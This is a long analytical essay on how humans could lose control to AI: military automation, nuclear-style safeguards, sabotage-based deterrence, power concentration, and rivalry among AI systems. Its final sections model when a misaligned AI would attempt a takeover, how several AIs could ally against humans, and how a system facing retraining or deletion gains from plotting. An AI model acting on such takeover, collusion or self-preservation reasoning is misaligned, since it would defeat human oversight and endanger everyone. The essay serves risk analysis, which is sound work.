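According to an article in Small Wars Journal, an online military publication, in a war between armies with AGI, the side that slows down to let humans intervene will have its forces "shattered". The article still calls for humans to decide whether to start a war. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that militaries do not necessarily want to remove humans from decisions, but that the pressure of war may push them to.

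Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They say requiring a human to approve every AI decision removes most of the benefit of automation, so the human tends to approve decisions without checking them or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. They put more hope in controls such as monitoring, fail-safes and limits on a system's permissions.

Pressure alone has not been enough to make armies hand over control. The best test so far is the war in Ukraine, where both sides have been under extreme pressure for years. Drones that fly themselves would be very valuable there, because each side jams the other's radio links. Yet Steckler reports that every uncrewed system still needs at least one human pilot, and that Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

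This reason may not last, however. Humans still outperform the available fully autonomous systems, but Ukraine has quickly adopted AI where it does better. AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%, and one company sells guidance modules for $300. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army has to launch about 1.3 drones for each one that arrives, instead of almost seven. If full autonomy someday offered a similar gain, armies would face the same pressure to adopt it. Steckler himself allows that a much larger and faster war, with most service members out of the line of fire, could change how much authority commanders keep.

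The history of earlier weapons gives some reason to expect delay. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, recalls that laser-guided bombs and the Navy's first networked battle management worked long before armed forces used them widely, partly because the services argued over them and doctrine changed slowly. She contrasts AI with these technologies. Software that helps existing staff do their jobs faster can avoid much of this delay, because nobody has to redesign the force around it.

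### AI in the headquarters

The clearest case is Maven, Palantir's targeting platform. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven during the 2026 campaign against Iran. A US official quoted by Steckler said that older image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

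An army could lose an effective human check on its strikes without changing any rule. Suppose 100 officers each spend ten hours a day checking targets. At 100 targets a day, they can spend ten hours of work on each. At 1,000 they have an hour, and at 5,000 they have 12 minutes. Officers would still approve every strike, but their approval would be a much weaker check. At the campaign's actual rate, they would have almost three hours per target, so the software's capacity is not evidence that real checks had become hasty.

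Military planning is also moving towards AI. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports that an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025 was assigned to build courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. An officer who picks one of several plans is formally in charge, but if AI writes all the plans and the intelligence reports behind them, the officer may never see the option that the AI would rather avoid.

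Steckler agrees that decision support is easier to automate than most military work. He also points out that the bombing of Iran has produced few favourable strategic results, so faster targeting has not transformed war. This counts against enthusiasts for military AI, but it is weaker evidence against lock-out, because an institution can come to rely on a tool that isn't transformative.

Formal rules leave armies plenty of room to hand control to AI. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Competition among suppliers weakens any restrictions that companies add themselves. When Anthropic demanded guardrails on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons in 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed Pentagon contracts without them, despite criticism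 and resignations.

AI use in one headquarters is still far from use across a whole army. Kane and Chaudhry write in War on the Rocks that the Pentagon has removed many of the barriers it could remove without a change in the law, but still lacks the staff, policies and infrastructure for broad adoption. Without these, they expect AI to stay in a handful of offices. However, an AI that took over by giving advice might need only a handful of offices, if they were the right ones.

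### What happens when soldiers cannot refuse

Even a president completely under an AI's influence would need people to carry out orders. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) examines how automation could remove that need.

An army carries out large orders by breaking them into smaller ones. "Take and hold this island" eventually becomes thousands of instructions about ships, landing craft and targets. Nearly everyone has to obey for this to work, but soldiers keep a little independence. They can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. The whole force therefore won't automatically carry out a corrupt order from the top.

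In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more and correctly treated the report as a false alarm. A well-designed AI might have reasoned the same way. But if every warning post ran the same AI and it reasoned badly, every post would make the same mistake, with no officer there to disagree.

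Torges expects automation to start at the bottom of the chain of command and move up. In the "loyal wingman" design, one crewed aircraft directs several autonomous drones, which replace human pilots who could have hesitated. A drone "mothership" can then coordinate the others, with a human giving it only a broad objective. If this continued, one person would eventually command a fully autonomous force, and anyone or anything that took control of that position would control the whole force.

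The danger grows long before that limit. Suppose an illegal order needs 50 commanders, each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, and one refusal stops it. The chance that all of them obey is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If automation leaves only five commanders, the chance rises to 59%. Real refusals are not independent, since officers watch each other, and one refusal often isn't enough. Even so, an illegal order is more likely to succeed when fewer people must obey it, so an army could remove most of its protection against such orders while still employing thousands of people in other jobs.

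Torges names three kinds of attacker: an outside enemy who hacks the network, an insider who uses it for a coup, and a misaligned AI system within it. The machines he describes are perfectly loyal to whoever commands them, which makes the first two cases easy to picture. A misaligned system would be disloyal, and thousands of copies of one AI model could all turn against their commanders at once, whereas soldiers who refuse an order usually do so for their own reasons and at different times.

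### Safeguards from nuclear command

Nuclear states have long had to guard enormous force that a few people control, and Torges borrows three kinds of safeguard from them.

Integrity of command means that weapons act only on genuine orders. Armies can ensure this with cryptographic codes and well-protected communications, which work well against hackers. These measures work against a misaligned AI only if it has no authority to issue orders itself, because an order from an AI that legitimately holds the codes would pass every check.

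Containment limits how much of the force any one part of the network can direct, and avoids weaknesses that all the parts share. For example, an attacker might need six of ten separate command systems. If each runs a different model with an independent 10% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least six are misaligned is about 1 in 7,000. If all ten run the same model, the chance is 10%. The Pentagon may be closer to the second case, because publicly released frontier models underpin its systems and adversaries can study those models without breaking into anything (Elbaum 2026, *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*). Using different models would help less if they cooperated, as the two rival systems do in the race ending.

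Soundness of command is about whether the order itself is acceptable. Armies could require more than one party to approve the deployment of forces, or build machines that refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality. The grounds would have to be narrow because an AI soldier's values matter much more if it has broad freedom to refuse.

Torges thinks commanders have good reason to adopt the first two safeguards, which protect their control, but often resist the third because it limits them. Nuclear command is not a very encouraging model, because an American president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement, and the officers who carry it out mainly check that the order is genuine.

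Leaders who reject such limits might want the power for themselves. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. This would not be an AI lock-out, since people would still be in control, but an army built to obey one person without question would also be the easiest kind for a misaligned AI to capture.

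### When an army could still take control back

No particular percentage of automated weapons marks the point after which an army can't take back control. An army that has automated only a tenth of its force could be helpless if that tenth includes its communications and air defences, while one that has automated nine-tenths could recover if people still charge the batteries. To take back control, enough people have to realise that they need to, and they have to be able to act without the system's cooperation and manage without it afterwards.

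At present, people could quite easily stop supplying a hostile system with drones. Soldiers switch on small drones by hand and launch larger ones from catapults, which in Ukraine break after about 20 launches. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day. If crews refused to prepare more, a hostile system with 100,000 drones ready to fly would run out in 11 days at that rate. It could do terrible damage in that time, but it could not hold a country. Automating rearmament and repair would therefore be a more important step than automating piloting.

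A commander might switch off an untrustworthy AI system in a minute but need more than a year to replace what it did. US Army operators of larger drones train for at least a year before flying real missions. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have F-16 fighters, the first arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently. An army that had dismissed its human pilots could face a similar wait, possibly in the middle of a war, so it could be locked into using the AI system even if the off switch still worked.

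Cheap drones don't create this problem. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." An army would find it far harder to stop using a system that plans its operations, assigns its targets and directs its supplies.

An AI that only gives advice is the easiest kind to disconnect, but people might never realise that they should disconnect it. In the race ending, each country's AI frightens that country's generals with reports of the other country's weapons. If the generals can check these reports only by asking the same AI, they have already lost an important part of their control, even if humans still operate every weapon.

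By these tests, the US military could take back control today. It fought for most of its history without Maven, many officers who did so are still serving, and most of its weapons need a person to fire them. Steckler's evidence therefore counts heavily against a military takeover in the next few years that depends on autonomous weapons. It is less relevant to the 2040s, or to a government that keeps its old army but lets AI decide what the army is for.

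### Signs of a handover

Some changes would be visible from outside. Training is one of the easiest to track, because armies have to recruit instructors and fund schools. If an army kept adding drones while its number of trained pilots fell, it would be losing its ability to fly them by hand. Contracts and budgets could show whether machines were taking over rearming and repair, and whether several command systems depended on one company's model.

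An army could test how much it depends on AI by holding regular exercises in which it switches the AI off for a week and measures how much worse it plans, supplies its units and fights. If commanders started cancelling these exercises because units could no longer function without the AI, the dependence would already be serious.

Human approval is harder to judge, because officers may rarely reject an AI's recommendations when those recommendations are good. Airports face the same difficulty with baggage screeners, and test them by inserting images of weapons into ordinary scans. During exercises, an army could insert faulty targets or plans among the AI's recommendations and record how many its officers caught and how long they spent on each. Most of these results would be secret, but a legislature could demand them.

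The United States has lost some of its capacity to run such tests. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered its operational testing office to cut nearly 74% of its staff and 80% of its budget. Steckler, who wants the military to adopt AI faster, thinks it should be expanding its testing teams instead.

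## Rival governments and companies

Even if an army's leaders failed to notice that they were losing control of their AI, other people would have good reason to watch for it. Foreign governments would fear the army's new power, and courts, legislators, rival politicians and competing companies at home would fear losing their own. Critics of lock-out scenarios therefore argue that anyone who nears decisive power, whether a person or an AI system, will face opponents with a motive and the means to stop them.

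Power is currently spread fairly widely. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns even 1%. Computing power is less evenly spread. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China 15%. Few countries could therefore match a leader's AI, but a state doesn't need a good data centre of its own to sabotage someone else's.

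A government can regulate a company, refuse its products or take it over. It can also deny equipment to foreign rivals, as the United States tries to do with its export controls on AI chips. Spies can steal a model or damage its training, and as a last resort an army can bomb the data centre. Companies have fewer options, but Segal points out that they could cut a weaker state off from models or computing power in a dispute over something like tax. Most of these tools would work against both an ambitious president and a misaligned AI system, provided that the system still depended on a few large, conspicuous data centres.

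### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed using such threats deliberately. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering an attack. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

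The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that something like this will happen by default, because no major power would stand by while a rival reached superintelligence. They want governments to make it less chaotic by discussing which projects they consider dangerous, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

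A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state using MAIM sabotages a rival's AI project before it is finished. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat can work even if the victim never finds out who carried out the sabotage.

The main criticism is that rivals may not be able to tell when to act. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this leaves almost no margin for error and that the line would be hard to detect from abroad. AI's contribution to research grows gradually, and a model that is good at ordinary programming is usually good at AI research too. Inspections would help, but states are supposed to obtain them by threatening sabotage, and without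 inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, makes a similar objection.

METR's recent work at Anthropic suggests that the critics are right about this. METR had access to information from inside the company and still could not determine how much progress had sped up or how much of the speedup AI had caused. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less than METR did.

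Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a company might quietly raise the share of its research done by AI from 60% to 90% without attracting attention.

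Critics also doubt that sabotage would achieve enough. MIRI notes that developers can restart training from a saved copy, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, and both projects continue more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres cost billions of dollars, give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground, and rely on a chip supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years.

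How often sabotage has to work depends on what a state thinks it could win. Let V be the value of winning and C the cost of having a project destroyed, each compared with stopping voluntarily, and let q be the chance that sabotage stops the project. Racing looks worthwhile if:

(1 − q) × V > q × C

If V is ten times C, sabotage has to succeed more than 91% of the time to make racing a bad bet. RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses essentially the same thing by halting its programme as by having it destroyed. That would make C close to zero, and only certain failure would deter a state that wanted to win. Threatening wider attacks raises C, and if C equalled V, a success rate just above 50% would be enough. But wider attacks are also more likely to start a war, so MIRI considers them a dangerous way to repair the plan.

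Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state that wanted to go ahead anyway would have to spend money protecting its project, and it might choose a less provocative method of research. Sabotage can also prevent a decisive strategic advantage without stopping AI development. If a leader is two months ahead and loses three months to sabotage, a rival takes the lead, though that rival may be no more careful.

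Governments would also have to be willing to act. The blogger thezvi argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that a state will be deterred only if it believes that a rival takes superintelligence seriously, will escalate, and will either succeed or start a total war. States have rarely attacked first to prevent a future threat, even when it made strategic sense. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it, and superintelligence is much harder to recognise than a bomb. The assumption that governments would act is the weakest part of the case for MAIM as a default. Intelligence services will certainly spy on foreign AI projects, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but a president who reads the resulting reports may still delay a response.

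MIRI would prefer to draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of computing power in data centres. These are easier to see, and a late response would matter less. However, countries would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI along with the danger.

### How a short lead can grow

Waiting another month could leave rivals much further behind. Cotra argued in *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026) that a small lead in time could become an enormous lead in capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for the previous couple of years. If AI greatly accelerated AI research, much more progress would fit into those few months, and the leader might soon have a system that neither ordinary institutions nor other companies' AI could defend against. Everyone else would then have to rely on the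 leader's own AI for protection against it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, can illustrate the size of this effect. Epoch AI reported in September that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a three-month lead is about 3.5 points. At ten times that pace, the same lead would be about 35 points, or two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Nobody knows whether research will become ten times faster, whether the index would still mean much at such scores, or how many points would amount to a decisive advantage.

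The gap would last only as long as the burst of progress. Suppose the follower reaches each level three months after the leader. Once progress slows to 14 points a year for both, the gap falls back to 3.5 points. The leader would therefore have to do something irreversible while far ahead. That could be feasible with cyberattacks or persuasion, but less so with new weapons if the factories had to wait several months for chips.

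Followers can also catch up by copying. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a common five-level scale of computer security, while only level five would keep out a well-resourced state. In the fast scenario, a rival that stole each new model one month after the leader finished it would be about 12 points behind instead of 35. Rivals can sometimes close part of the gap legally by paying for access to a model and training their own on its answers. But a stolen model still needs chips to run on, and a country with a fifth of the leader's computing power could run far fewer copies.

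Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether a slight lead is worth much. They imagine numbered levels of AI capability, where a state at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. Nuclear weapons, for example, could still protect a country whose AI was a little worse. A decisive advantage therefore looks unlikely as long as progress is gradual. This argument does not address Cotra's point that automated research could put a competitor 15 levels behind even if it were no further behind in time.

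The leading developers are currently very close. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 on Epoch AI's index in early November, five points above the previous high. About a week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Five points is about four months of progress at the recent pace, but Anthropic's measured lead disappeared much sooner. However, these scores only cover models that outsiders can test, so a company that kept its best system for its own research could be further ahead than anyone else realised.

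### Company leaders and their governments

Torges, writing for Forethought, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control of the future. Company leaders account for a fairly small share of that, partly because a company that pulled far ahead would still have to deal with a government. The two most likely routes are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or that the head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company.

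Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%. A company acting alone would have to overcome its own government, which would probably notice its growing power and could step in. A head of government already controls much of the machinery that would normally intervene. The numbers are rough because Torges combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Torges also assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment works. If there were a 50% chance of both, the risk from this source would be 11 or 12%.

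Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over guardrails in late 2025 and early 2026 supports the view that a government can hurt a company that resists it. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Segal describes as an apparent attempt to punish the company and intimidate others. The threat was more credible because other companies were willing to take Anthropic's place.

But the Pentagon was also using Anthropic's Claude in its operations in Iran at the time, so it depended on the company it was punishing. It also had not entirely got its way. Wired, in a report that Segal cites, wrote that a judge found the Pentagon's attempt to cripple Anthropic troublesome. The government could risk this fight because several companies sold AI of similar quality. If one of them had been two and a half years ahead, the Pentagon would have had to accept its terms, take over the company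 or use worse AI.

Governments can also choose not to use their power. In late September, CNN reported that OpenAI had confirmed its agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. A few days later, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Drawing on a Politico report, Görgen (2026) notes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the job of receiving reports or imposing penalties.

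The government had a strong reason to check the companies that week, and ample power to do so. This counts against the assumption that people with the motive and means to stop a dangerous project will do so. It also suggests that 8% could be too low, since that figure relies on governments stepping in. But agents wandering into government websites is far less serious than a company seizing power, and a president might react very differently to a threat to the presidency.

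In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call the Anthropic dispute a warning shot. Either outcome of such a dispute can worry people. If the company wins, unelected executives set limits on the army, and if the government wins, its leader gets powerful AI with fewer limits, which is a small step toward the second of Torges's large routes.

### Losing influence to other people

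A president or executive who wants to seize power today needs soldiers to obey, civil servants to carry out decisions, and most people to keep working. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove this need, even in an established democracy.

The simplest way is to replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader. A head of state could push for military AI that puts the leader's commands above the law. Loyal AI in the civil service could help with surveillance, censorship and propaganda long before any robots were armed. Strikes and civil disobedience would then achieve much less, because AI could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could even do without the supporters who helped with the coup.

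AI systems might also have secret loyalties. Without any other human knowing, the head of an AI company could tell its AI workforce to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation would then design its successors. Military robots built this way could pass every security test and turn on the government after the army had deployed them. Finally, a few senior people might have exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at developing weapons, planning, persuasion or hacking, and use it to gain power until they could take over.

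A human takeover of this kind works best if alignment succeeds, because the people seizing power need AI that reliably obeys them. The LessWrong post *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* warns that such AI could produce states that are more stable and more totalitarian than any in history. This would not strictly be a lock-out, but the difference would be small for everyone outside the ruling group. They could not vote the rulers out, and the rulers would no longer need their work or obedience.

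Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if misaligned AI turns out to be an unrealistic threat, catastrophic misuse may become more likely. As a hypothetical example, if misaligned AI has a 10% chance of taking over once superintelligence exists, and Torges's 23% applies to all the remaining cases, the chance that most people lose their influence is about 31%. More than two-thirds of that chance comes from cases where alignment worked.

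Some precautions help with both, since auditors would look for a hidden loyalty to a chief executive in much the same way as for a hidden goal of the AI's own. Davidson and his co-authors also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and AI projects to share their best systems with more than one group. These measures preserve rivals who could resist a coup, but rivalry also has drawbacks.

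### How rivalry rewards haste

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. If neither of two states races to build AI as capable as the best humans, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points instead of 3.

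Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then cut the payoff when both states race from 2 to 1, because racing makes catastrophes more likely. This makes the race worse but gives neither state a reason to leave it, since 1 is still better than the 0 it would get by holding back alone. Their doubts about decisive advantage matter more. If falling slightly behind does not lead to domination, a state that holds back while its rival races might get 2 instead of 0. If winning alone is also worth less than 3, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. The particular numbers mean little, as they acknowledge, but the example shows why leaders who believe in a decisive advantage are hard to talk out of racing.

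Racing affects safety partly by leaving less time for research. If it doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Companies also put more people and computing power into capabilities, which leaves fewer people for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model from Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as the most capable AI stays within the range that developers know how to handle. Tests can reveal that a company is about to leave that range, but they are of little use if competition keeps the company from stopping. A developer with a three-month lead can spend up to three months investigating a worrying result and still finish first, but only a week if its lead is one week.

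The committee in *AI 2027* faces this choice when it votes to keep using Agent-4 with a Chinese rival two months behind. According to thezvi's account, *Superintelligence Strategy* also accepts that competition could lead states to tolerate a high risk of losing control. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on rivals to prevent a lock-out, because a rival that might sabotage a reckless project also gives the project's leaders a reason to take such risks.

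Rivalry also encourages people to delegate more to AI systems. A developer that has people check every experiment will fall behind one that lets AI systems run thousands of experiments overnight and design their own successors. Armies face the same pressure when they decide how much to automate. Each step may be small and easy to justify, but together the steps give a misaligned system more chances to act without anyone watching.

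Cotra recognises that keeping several companies level would stop any one of them from dominating the rest, but that a tighter race would leave less room for work on alignment and control. She also thinks it would be difficult to keep them level. She is more interested in two other rules. One would require companies to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally. The other would require them to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this.

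The first rule would make it much harder to build a private lead, but it would also give more people, including hackers, access to the most capable models. The second does less to stop a government that can rewrite the law. Both would need a third party to verify that companies comply, and the commitment signed at the White House in September does not provide for one.

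## Rival AI systems

A company or government that pulled ahead might also have to contend with AI systems built by others. Critics of lock-out scenarios argue that a misaligned AI would exist alongside systems trained by other companies, which would probably have different goals. If it plotted against humans, those systems could expose it, fight it, or seek a better deal from humans. In the race ending, they don't stop the plot because the only rival AI of comparable strength joins it.

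The objection depends on a multipolar world, with several competing AI systems. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues that this is more likely than a single dominant system, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware can only grow so fast, and the leading developers are closely matched. *The Polarity Problem* suggests that multipolar worlds tend to be safer.

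However, adding developers makes both aligned and misaligned systems more likely. Suppose each of four companies has an independent 30% chance of aligning its best AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is 76%, but the chance that at least one fails is over 99%. Safety then depends on whether the aligned systems can hold back the misaligned ones. According to the AI Futures Project, each side has advantages. An aligned system can truthfully say that it is aligned, and humans may give it more computing power. A misaligned system can break laws without asking permission, and can exploit any field in which attack is easier than defence.

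Some critics think most AI systems would have no reason to fight. Powerful people mostly trade with weaker ones instead of robbing them, since theft is risky and weakens the rules that protect the thief's own property. AI systems will also become obsolete as newer models appear, so they might want laws that protect the obsolete, which would help humans too. But property rules can protect the strong without protecting everyone. European colonial powers, for example, often respected each other's claims while taking land from the people who lived on it.

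### Premature bids for power

The blogger titotal argues that rivalry would push AI systems into attacking too early. titotal borrows a common assumption from pessimists, that each AI single-mindedly pursues a fixed goal. On that assumption, a system whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips is a mortal enemy of one whose goal is pencils, and even of its own next version if the developers have adjusted the goal. A misaligned system couldn't wait for a safe moment to attack, because new rivals would keep arriving.

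In titotal's simple model, the system has to defeat humanity and then win a war against the other AIs. Its chance of ending up in control is P/N, where P is its chance of defeating humanity and N is the number of equally matched AIs. Both numbers grow over time. If P starts at 1% and doubles every year, while N starts at 1 and grows by half every year, the system's overall chance rises from 1% to 5.6% after six years, so it should wait. If the two growth rates are swapped, its chance falls to 0.2% over the same period, so it does best to attack immediately, although it will almost certainly fail.

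titotal thinks that taking over the world is very hard and that early AGI will be badly flawed, so the second case seems more likely. People would then see a long run of failed attacks, along with old versions sabotaging new ones and AI systems informing on each other. One system might even stage an attack by a rival to frighten people into slowing down AI development. A slow takeover would therefore come with plenty of warning shots.

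Rivalry between AIs is a good reason to doubt stories in which several hostile AIs wait quietly for decades, but it is less reassuring about whether an attack would succeed. If 50 systems each make an independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 39%. titotal accepts that one of them could get lucky, but expects people to improve their defences after the first few failures.

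An alliance would let the systems wait, but titotal doubts that it would last. In an illustrative game, two AIs that build up power together each have a 50% chance of final victory. If only one strikes, its chance is 51% and the other's is 10%. If both strike, each has a 20% chance. Striking is better whatever the other does, so the alliance collapses. But if striking first gave 49% instead of 51%, each AI would do best to wait as long as it expected the other to wait. Whether an alliance would last therefore depends largely on how much advantage a surprise attack gives, which nobody can know without knowing the weapons.

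### When an attempt is worth making

titotal's systems gamble because nothing short of victory is worth anything to them. Carlsmith's framework for AI power-seeking, which he published after his report on the six premises, allows for an AI that could also do fairly well by behaving. It treats a takeover attempt as a choice. The AI must be able to make and follow plans, and it must care about results in the world far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful. It must also expect more from trying than from its best harmless alternative.

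Whether an AI would attempt a takeover rather than comply depends on its chance of success, how much it would value success, how bad failure would be for it, how strongly it objects to means such as lying or killing, and how much it gets by complying. Carlsmith points out that classic arguments for AI risk make most of these factors irrelevant by assuming that the AI could take over very easily in many different ways. If it could easily fail, the details of what it wants start to matter.

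Leaving scruples aside, let p be the chance of success, S the value of success, F the value of failure and C the value of compliance. The AI should try if:

p × S + (1 − p) × F > C

Suppose success is worth 1 to an AI, failure 0 and compliance 0.1. A lone AI should attempt a lock-out if its chance of success is above 10%. If four AIs work together and split the gains equally, success is worth only 0.25 to each, so the chance has to be above 40%.

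Partners can still make an attempt worthwhile by improving its chances. If complying is worth 0.1, an AI with an 8% chance of succeeding alone would comply. But if four such systems have a 60% chance together and would share the gains equally, each can expect 0.15 from joining. A stronger AI is harder to recruit. One with a 20% chance alone already expects 0.2, so it would join a group of four only if the group's chance were above 80%.

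The result depends heavily on the value of compliance. The table shows the chance of success an attempt must exceed if shares are equal and failure is worth 0.

| Value of compliance | Alone | Two partners | Four partners | Ten partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 4% | 8% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 20% | 40% | Never worth it |
| 0.3 | 30% | 60% | Never worth it | Never worth it |

When compliance is worth 0.3 to each system, four partners would not attempt a plot even if they were certain to win, because each would get only 0.25. Developers could make compliance worth more by giving AI systems some of what they want. They can also unintentionally make it worth less, because a system that expects them to retrain or delete it next week gets almost nothing from complying. Such a system might join even a plot with many partners and a low chance of success.

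Making failure worse also deters an attempt. If failure is worth −0.1 instead of 0, perhaps because people would respond by banning something the AI values, the chance of success needed to justify an attempt rises from 10% to 18% for a lone AI and from 40% to 57% for each of four partners.

The example also assumes that a quarter of the winnings is worth a quarter as much as all of them. An AI with modest goals might value a quarter of the world's resources at 0.9, in which case four partners need only an 11% chance of success. But an AI this easy to satisfy might also be content with something humans could give it. If it valued compliance at 0.5, the four would need a 56% chance.

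### Alliances against humans

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a Cold Takes essay by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, argues that a balance of power among AI systems need not protect humans. If the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to work together, it matters little how many companies own them. The important comparison is between the numbers and resources of all the AIs and those of all the humans.

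Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. That would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population, even before the copies earned money to rent more hardware. That many copies could be dangerous without being cleverer than people. He also expects few isolated uprisings by AIs. Most people in a revolution likewise avoid doomed attacks on the government until they see a chance to act together, and then things move quickly.

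Karnofsky's argument is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks that spreading AI around is enough to make it safe. But he doesn't show that the systems would form an alliance. He assumes at the start that they coordinate, and leaves their reasons for doing so to other essays. Carlsmith also takes alliances seriously, and is more optimistic about preventing one AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage than about preventing several AIs with different values from gaining one together.

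The systems might cooperate easily if similar training had given them similar goals. Companies train their models on much of the same text, with similar methods, and reward them for similar tasks. Copies of one model should be even more alike, so a million copies might count as a single player in titotal's war. If four AIs wanted the same outcome, they would not have to divide anything. Each would value their joint success at 1, and the chance of success they needed would fall from 40% back to 10%.

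However, systems with similar goals can also come into conflict. Two systems that want research to advance, no matter who does it, can easily cooperate, but two that each want to control the most computing power can't both succeed. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* has both kinds of goal, since it wants to advance research and to expand its own influence. Similar training could plausibly produce either kind, so it is weak evidence that two systems would ally unless we know which goals they share.

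### What would make a deal credible

Rivals with conflicting goals could still make a deal to avoid a war. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen imagines that a fight between Agent-5 and its Chinese rival would destroy both of them half the time, leave Agent-5 in control 40% of the time and leave the rival in control 10% of the time. If both care only about their expected share, any split that gives Agent-5 between 40% and 90% is better for both than fighting.

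Agreeing on a split is easier than trusting the others to honour it. If each of the four partners in the earlier example saw a 50% chance that the others would cheat it out of its share, the expected value of that share would halve to 0.125. They would then need more than an 80% chance of success instead of 40%.

In *AI 2027*, the two rival systems enforce their compromise by jointly designing a successor that carries it out and replaces them in stages. Suppose one side breaks the deal when the successor runs 30% of each side's infrastructure. That side has to fight with its remaining 70% against everything its opponent has, plus the 30% of its own infrastructure that now enforces the treaty. If the two sides started out equal, it would be outmatched 1.3 to 0.7.

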